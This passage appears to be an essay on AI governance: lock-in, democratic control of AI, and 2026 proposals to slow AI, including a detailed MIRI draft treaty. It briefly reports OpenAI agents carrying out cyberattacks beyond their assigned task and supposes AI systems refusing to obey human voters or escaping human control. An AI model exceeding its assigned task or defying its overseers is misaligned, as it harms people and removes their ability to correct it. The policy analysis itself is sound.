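Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, replies that practically irreversible change is an ordinary part of life. For example, parents who speak a minor language may each decide to bring up their children in a more useful one. Two generations later, nobody speaks the old language, although no one proposed to abolish it. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more interference in people's lives than preventing a nuclear war. His third worry about global control is therefore that even the pause for thought would require a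 powerful and intrusive world government.

Hanson also doubts that the pause would end. People would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the pause took a strong consensus, any small group could veto it, and the pause might go on forever. A sunset clause would help, but anyone in a hurry to settle the stars could then refuse to compromise and wait for the pause to expire.

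Supporters could reply that a long reflection needs to prohibit only a few actions, such as launching probes that copy themselves across the galaxy. Languages and fashions could change as usual. Hanson accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, so the two sides disagree partly about how short the list of banned actions could be. A short list would require less policing, but it would also let people's values drift during the period meant for working out which values are right.

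A long list would create a different risk. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), ask how a society could reflect for 200 years without stopping economic growth or being transformed by it. At 3% annual growth, the economy would become about 370 times larger (they say 360). If ordinary public debate already counts as reflection, they don't see what new process the proposal would add. An artificial superintelligence might do the thinking in an hour, but then society would have to decide whether to obey conclusions that most people found strange.

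### Aiming for a good position

MacAskill's viatopia is less restrictive, because it describes a good position for a society to be in and does not require a pause. It might include peace, abundance, scientific knowledge, low risk of catastrophe and good collective decision-making. He formally defines it as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. For example, a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 50% chance of a worthless one would exactly meet this threshold.

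Goldstein and Salib worry that a threshold like this could encourage people to take power by force. In their example, a small group with good morals could try to end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The plan has a 20% chance of working, and if it works, the resulting society would be half as valuable as the best feasible future. Keeping democracy would certainly lead to a future 45% as valuable as the best. If failure has no value, seizing power has an expected value of just 10% of the best future, but it is the only option that could produce a society that meets the definition.

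This is a good objection to treating viatopia as a target to hit at any cost. It is weaker against MacAskill's definition, which is about expected value. A society about to attempt the coup would have an expected value of 10%, and nobody who cared about expected value would prefer that to 45%. The danger is that the plotters would overestimate their morals and their chance of success. If they thought the plan was certain to work, they would compare 50% with 45% and go ahead.

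### Keeping options open by closing others

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that is stable against everything except voting and a few other endorsed sources of change. This would let later generations choose their own long-term future, but somebody would have to decide which sources of change to endorse, and then protect that decision against people who disagree with it.

Goldstein and Salib face this problem when they consider whether AI systems should vote. Unlike parents, the creators of AI systems may be able to produce new voters cheaply and reliably control their politics. If a country had 50 million human voters and each AI voter cost £10 to create, anyone with a little over £500 million could buy a majority. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting the share of votes that AI systems can have, limiting how fast they can reproduce, or requiring random variation in the political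 views of new ones. They add that many such rules would have to be part of the constitution, because the first party to manufacture a majority could repeal ordinary laws.

Entrenching a cap on AI votes would keep elections meaningful, and so seems to protect people's ability to change course. But if some AI systems turn out to have feelings and interests of their own, the cap could deny most of the population an equal say, and the people best placed to lift it would be those who benefited from it. The founders could reduce this risk by providing a slow way to change the cap, such as two referendums ten years apart, but the excluded systems would still depend on voters' goodwill.

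Even a rule that only postpones a decision can close off options. Because the universe is expanding, more of it moves permanently out of reach every year. A society that delays settling space to keep its options open will have slightly less space to settle. This loss might be well worth accepting, but the society needs some view about what its options are worth to weigh those it loses by waiting against those it would lose by settling now.

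### Markets and elections

Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic government, reformed to fit new conditions, should manage the far future, including the settlement of space. They think that people who worry about the distant future have neglected these existing ways of steering it. Markets offer people choices at different prices, and those choices reveal knowledge that people cannot easily put into words. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. Voters need only notice that things are going badly and vote for somebody else, without knowing the best policy in advance. The ability to vote out bad rulers becomes more valuable as the range of possible futures widens and mistakes become easier to entrench.

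Goldstein and Salib think that predictions of lock-in repeat Marx's mistake of following a trend forward without asking how institutions would respond. Marx correctly identified forces that pushed wages down and concentrated wealth, but he did not foresee how much liberal societies would adapt. They built welfare states, and their workers became much richer. Goldstein and Salib also point out that no institution in history has been as dominant as the one *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist largely to prevent such an institution from emerging.

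Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a good future depends on moral progress, because markets can make selfish people better off. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith assumes instead that a good future needs at least some people with power who care about what is good. Who is right depends on what makes a life go well. If a good life means getting what one wants, markets help a great deal, provided that everyone has enough money. But if people can want the wrong things, an efficient market will supply those too, and Goldstein and Salib accept that locking in bad values would then be more worrying.

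Elections can correct a mistake only if it leaves enough people alive and able to vote, so they would not help after a black ball had destroyed civilisation. They also do less to reverse decisions about property in space, which MacAskill fears the first to arrive will keep indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib answer that trade moves resources to those who value them most, and that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. But the first owner still gets paid when a resource is sold. And the American government had to break up Standard Oil, which was possible because the government was stronger than the company.

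### When one owner has the machines

The argument for elections is weakest if one company or government controls nearly all the useful AI. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democratic politics might work very differently depending on who owns the AI. The table lists their main cases and a likely obstacle to correcting mistakes in each.

| Owner of the most productive AI | Source of most tax revenue | Possible obstacle to correction |
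|---|---|---|
| Many people, using cheap models | Many citizens | The ordinary faults of democracy |
| A few competing companies | Those companies | They might act together |
| One company | That company | Its systems might enforce the law |
| The government | No taxpayer, because it owns the AI | It might no longer need its citizens |
| The AI systems themselves | AI workers | They might refuse to obey human voters |

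*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens. Economists have made similar claims about states funded by oil. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory applies to states such as those in the Gulf, which own the oil and need only a few citizens to extract it. They argue that if citizens own the AI, a government that wants to tax it still needs their cooperation. They are probably right about AI that many people own, but a government that owns the dominant AI would closely resemble the Gulf states in their account. They mention Norway as an oil-rich country that remained responsive to voters, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and needed private companies to extract it.

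If one private company owned all the AI, Goldstein and Salib think that voters could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. They rely on selectorate theory, according to which leaders stay in power by satisfying the people whose support they need. A leader who has £1 billion to spend and needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them £1 million. If the leader needs ten million supporters, each would get only £100, so spending the money on hospitals and roads would please them more. A democratic leader, who needs many supporters, should therefore side with the voters against the company.

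Parliament could pass such a law, but someone would have to enforce it. If the company's AI systems ran the police and the army and obeyed the company, the leader would need the company's support more than the voters'. According to the theory, the leader would then favour the company. Elections, like better coordination tools, are therefore more useful for preventing this situation than for ending it.

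Goldstein and Salib also use a theory of democracy that gives mixed support to their conclusion. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites gave poor people the vote because they feared revolution. Poor people would not have believed a promise of higher taxes on the rich, since elites could break it once the danger passed, but the right to vote was harder to take back. If AI made revolution hopeless, this reason for sharing power would disappear. Goldstein and Salib reply that new weapons might make ordinary citizens more dangerous to their rulers, and that AI systems might have demands of their own. But such weapons would make it harder to keep everyone else safe, and the AI systems' demands would not help if the systems were loyal to the rulers.

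Why a pluralistic society would agree to create a dominant institution is still a good question. Rival states might agree to one to escape a war, or voters might accept one after a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Or one group might gain such a large lead that it didn't need anyone else's agreement.

### The facts in dispute

One of the most important unknowns is therefore how large a lead one country could gain. Assadi estimates that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world's output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. If that country's output grew relative to everyone else's by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach about 75%. Even a share that large might not let it rule the world. North Korea's economy is about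 a twentieth of the size of South Korea's, yet its weapons could do great harm to anyone who attacked it. People who expect fast, uneven growth and weapons that favour the attacker have more reason to fear a takeover than those who expect several powers to advance together.

Estimates of how much protection the world needs also depend on whether defences can keep up with dangerous inventions. Countries can protect themselves with limited cooperation if vaccines, air filters and secure software can stop most attacks. The case for global policing becomes much stronger if a few people can destroy a city with materials anyone can buy, because local defence may not be enough. Researchers can study how well defences work against particular weapons, but they cannot rule out a dangerous invention that nobody has thought of.

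People also disagree about whether further thought would bring their values together. It might, partly because, as Assadi suggests, some moral disputes may really be about facts. A long reflection could then produce wide agreement. But if values keep diverging, or if competition shapes them more than argument does, extra time may only help the group that uses it best. Shorter experiments in deliberation cannot settle this, because their participants return to a society that is still changing.

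The remaining dispute is about what happens to a government with no rivals. Caplan expects a totalitarian one to become more stable, while Hanson suspects that any world government might decay. There have been isolated states but never a world government, so neither view can be tested directly without creating one.

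## Would an agreement to slow AI entrench those who sign it?

The speed of AI progress partly determines how large a lead one country or company can gain. In 2026, many of the people building AI called for a way to slow its development, and critics asked who would benefit from a slowdown.

A developer that slows down alone mostly gives up its lead to a competitor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, the two-player form of a collective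 action problem.

Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers get 50 each if both slow down. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning it. But if either races, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which the prize is destroyed and each developer loses 100.

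| Result for one developer | 10% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50 | 50 |
| It races alone | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 35 | 5 |
| It slows down alone | −10 | −30 |

If two developers both put the danger at 10%, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties for as long as it lasts. At 30%, each would rather slow down if it were sure the other would too. Like users of an inferior keyboard, they then mainly need reassurance that others will change as well. Scher and colleagues, who think nobody would win a race to superintelligence, call the incentive to cheat illusory. But an agreement must also restrain members who put the danger at 10%, so the least worried member largely determines how strict it must be.

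### What people proposed and signed in 2026

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They wanted "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

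In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for slower improvement now. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He hoped a slowdown would give safety research "an extra year or two".

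Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China. He acknowledges that the second step would need government support because some of it is legally difficult. Competition law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back better products.

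Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed to admit evaluators, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

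*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. None of its four promises concerns speed, so a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it can.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This gave the two governments a place to negotiate limits but did not commit either to any.

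*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) discusses principles for legislation and what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his five elements as the minimum a good law should contain and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

The binding duties are older and narrower. California and New York require by law that developers of the most advanced models publish test results and a safety framework, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with American export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A government can therefore already hold back a product without an agreement, and the developers have no vote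 on when it does so. But these rules do not limit how large a model a company may train or how quickly it may improve one.

### A treaty that would stop the race

People have been drafting stronger arrangements for several years. *Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways for developers to stop work when a model fails a safety test, ranging from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is much more detailed, though they accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

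The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the arithmetic that goes into training a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already carried out.

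To enforce this, governments would need to know where the chips are. The draft gives them 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities they have declared. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip; 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a hobbyist is unlikely to break the rules by accident, and anyone trying to cheat would need far more hardware.

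Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing by using cameras, measuring electricity use and rerunning declared work. They could also require slower connections between chips, which would let people use a finished model but make it impractical to train a large new one. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Limits on hardware would not be enough for a long halt, because programmers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a model that had taken 10²⁴ FLOP to train could be matched with about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 chips could perform in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Inspectors could interview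 researchers and track where they work.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and would at first be its only members. The council acts by consensus, and either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that handles inspections. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

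The council can also amend the treaty. Other members may suggest amendments, and the council must invite them to a review conference every three years, but it need not adopt their proposals. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, yet their treaty text requires only the council's agreement. Two governments could therefore change the duties of a hundred others without their ratification, which even the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not allow.

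A member can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and the equipment for making more. If there is credible evidence that a former member, or a country that never joined, is working towards superintelligence, members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

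### Shielding the leaders

Critics of Amodei's proposal mostly worry about competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies far more than rich, established ones, and might also hold back open models, which anyone can download and run. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to evaluate it. A company with revenue of $50 million could not match that.

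Amodei points out that the laws he has supported in California and New York exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million from their main burdens. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions free them from compliance costs. Willison reports that Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open models.

Whether an agreement entrenches the leading company depends as much on the form of the limit as on its cost. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a newcomer's scores 60. Under a ceiling of 110, the newcomer can catch up. If the agreement instead lets each company improve by 10% a year, and both do, the newcomer stays 40% behind for as long as the agreement lasts.

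The ceiling in the MIRI draft applies only to new training. By mid-2025 there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could keep running and selling them, while nobody else could train a rival of the same size. What a company may have would depend on what it built before a certain date, as with the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff. The advantage would be smaller because many of these models are open, and the leading companies would lose the future products that investors are paying for. Still, a company whose best model is private could keep an advantage that competitors would not be allowed to remove.

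In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he thinks a company that is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public should not set the pace for everybody. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that bank inspectors are effective because the government can punish a bank, while the evaluators in Amodei's plan have no such backing.

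This argument is stronger than pointing out who benefits, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs. It supports having a government set and enforce the limits, which Amodei says he wants too. They differ on how much the companies should do on their own until then.

### Fixing the order of states

Amodei wants any slowdown to leave China behind the United States and its allies, and supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Decoder described an earlier essay of his as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Alberto quotes a passage from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

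This is a practical problem as well as a question of fairness, because Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation. A country has little reason to accept permanent second place if it thinks it could catch up by refusing.

The MIRI draft avoids that by giving China the same veto as the United States, but it gives every other country a lower status. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get permission from the American and Chinese governments, whose companies may be its competitors. Brazil could refuse to join, but members would then stop selling it AI chips. The council can admit more countries only if both existing members agree.

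Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that these two countries already have most of the power over AI, and that an agreement is easier to revise when fewer parties have to consent. They have a point, since requiring 190 signatures would let any government block an urgent change. But a council can be small enough to act quickly and still be accountable to others. The Montreal Protocol has stayed easy to tighten even though developing countries can block a change.

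### Other uses for the inspectors

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. The technical body would hold a register of the world's large AI clusters and would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. To protect secrets, the draft requires a log of who sees the data and forbids inspectors to take any away. If confidential verification methods become reliable enough, they could reduce how much the inspectors see.

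The draft also allows more direct control, through chips that the council can switch off remotely if it cannot verify what they are doing. The same switch would work in a trade dispute. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version that they left out of their text, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. This might deter either from leaving the agreement, but a mistake or a hacker could do great damage.

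One cited precedent is the American government's use of arms-export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. It shows that a government can control research for decades, and can also apply powers meant for weapons to software that ordinary people use to protect their privacy.

### A halt with no end date

The treaty would have unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues say the halt might last decades and suggest conditions that could justify ending it, such as several years of success in solving safety problems. Governments might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. But the treaty's articles include none of these conditions and leave the decision to the council.

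Because the council acts by consensus, the halt continues whenever its members disagree. If the United States thought that superintelligence had become safe, China could still keep the ban in place, either because it disagreed or because it preferred the world as it was. Hanson made a similar objection to the long reflection. The officials who license research in each country would also have a reason to keep the ban, since their jobs would depend on it, though some of them might sincerely judge that the danger remained.

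### If nobody slows down

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely than a halt to produce permanent authoritarian rule. If one company learned to control a superintelligence, they argue, between one and ten unelected people might command the most powerful technology in history, and there may be no way to remove them. A halt would at least allow time to build institutions that could hold such people in check.

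This reply is strong because most of the ways people resist a new ruler work only while the ruler still needs those people. A halt is also easier to reverse than a seizure of power, as long as someone other than those who benefit from the halt can lift it. The MIRI draft does not guarantee this.

The reply also assumes that developers will learn to control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to do so, in which case the main danger is losing control to the AI itself. Either outcome would be a reason to prefer a halt to an uncontrolled race, but not a reason to prefer this treaty to one with a broader council or an expiry date.

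### The treaty and the accord compared

The accord's terms come from the quotations in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* and the description in Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

| | MIRI draft treaty | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on progress | Bans large training runs and some research | None |
| Revision | The United States and China, by consensus | No stated procedure, though the companies will meet to set standards |
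| Exit | A year's notice and the loss of large chip clusters | No stated procedure or penalty |
| Independent verification | International inspectors, and American and Chinese intelligence | An outside auditor for each company, with no common method |
| Expiry | None | None stated |
| People left out | Other members can propose changes; non-members lose access to chips | No stated role for smaller developers, users or other countries |

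The accord does not address most of what would make it hard to change. It also does not specify who chooses the auditors or whether their findings will be public. A company that broke its promises would risk only embarrassment and perhaps new legislation, so the accord hardly entrenches anyone at present.

An agreement to slow AI could entrench the companies that sign it if their standards later become law. The six companies plan to agree on standards and best practices, and the accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress adopted standards that these companies had already built their systems around, new companies would have to meet rules written by their largest competitors. This could happen even if the signatories did not intend it. Congress could avoid it by giving small developers and outside experts a say before any standard becomes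 law.

### What better drafting could fix

Many worries about who controls an agreement depend on its design. A treaty could require amendments to have the consent of the United States, China and a majority of the other members. It could let newcomers train models as large as those already on sale, or require owners of the largest private models to license them on fair terms. A common fund could choose and pay the evaluators. Each national law that restricts research could lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it, even if the treaty continued.

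The burdens on people who want to leave or keep their work private are harder to avoid. Any agreement that stops a race has to detect large training runs, including those of people who did not consent to the agreement. It also has to make leaving difficult, because a country that left with its chips could restart the race within weeks. Better drafting can limit what inspectors learn and who may act on it, but a treaty that nobody can verify or enforce would probably not last long enough to entrench anything.

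How intrusive the agreement must be depends heavily on how long it has to work. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of better methods would reduce the computation needed for a result that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would still take 16 chips 81 days. A pause of the length Amodei has in mind might therefore need only inspections of large data centres, without a ban on research. A halt of several decades would need more than that, unless progress in methods slowed on its own.

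If everyone knows that a short agreement will end in two years, each side can spend that time collecting chips, and the race may resume faster than before. The MIRI draft lets the council limit yearly chip production partly for this reason. A short pause would need a similar limit. It would also need a renewal vote well before the final day, so that members who wanted more time could ask for it before the others started preparing to race.
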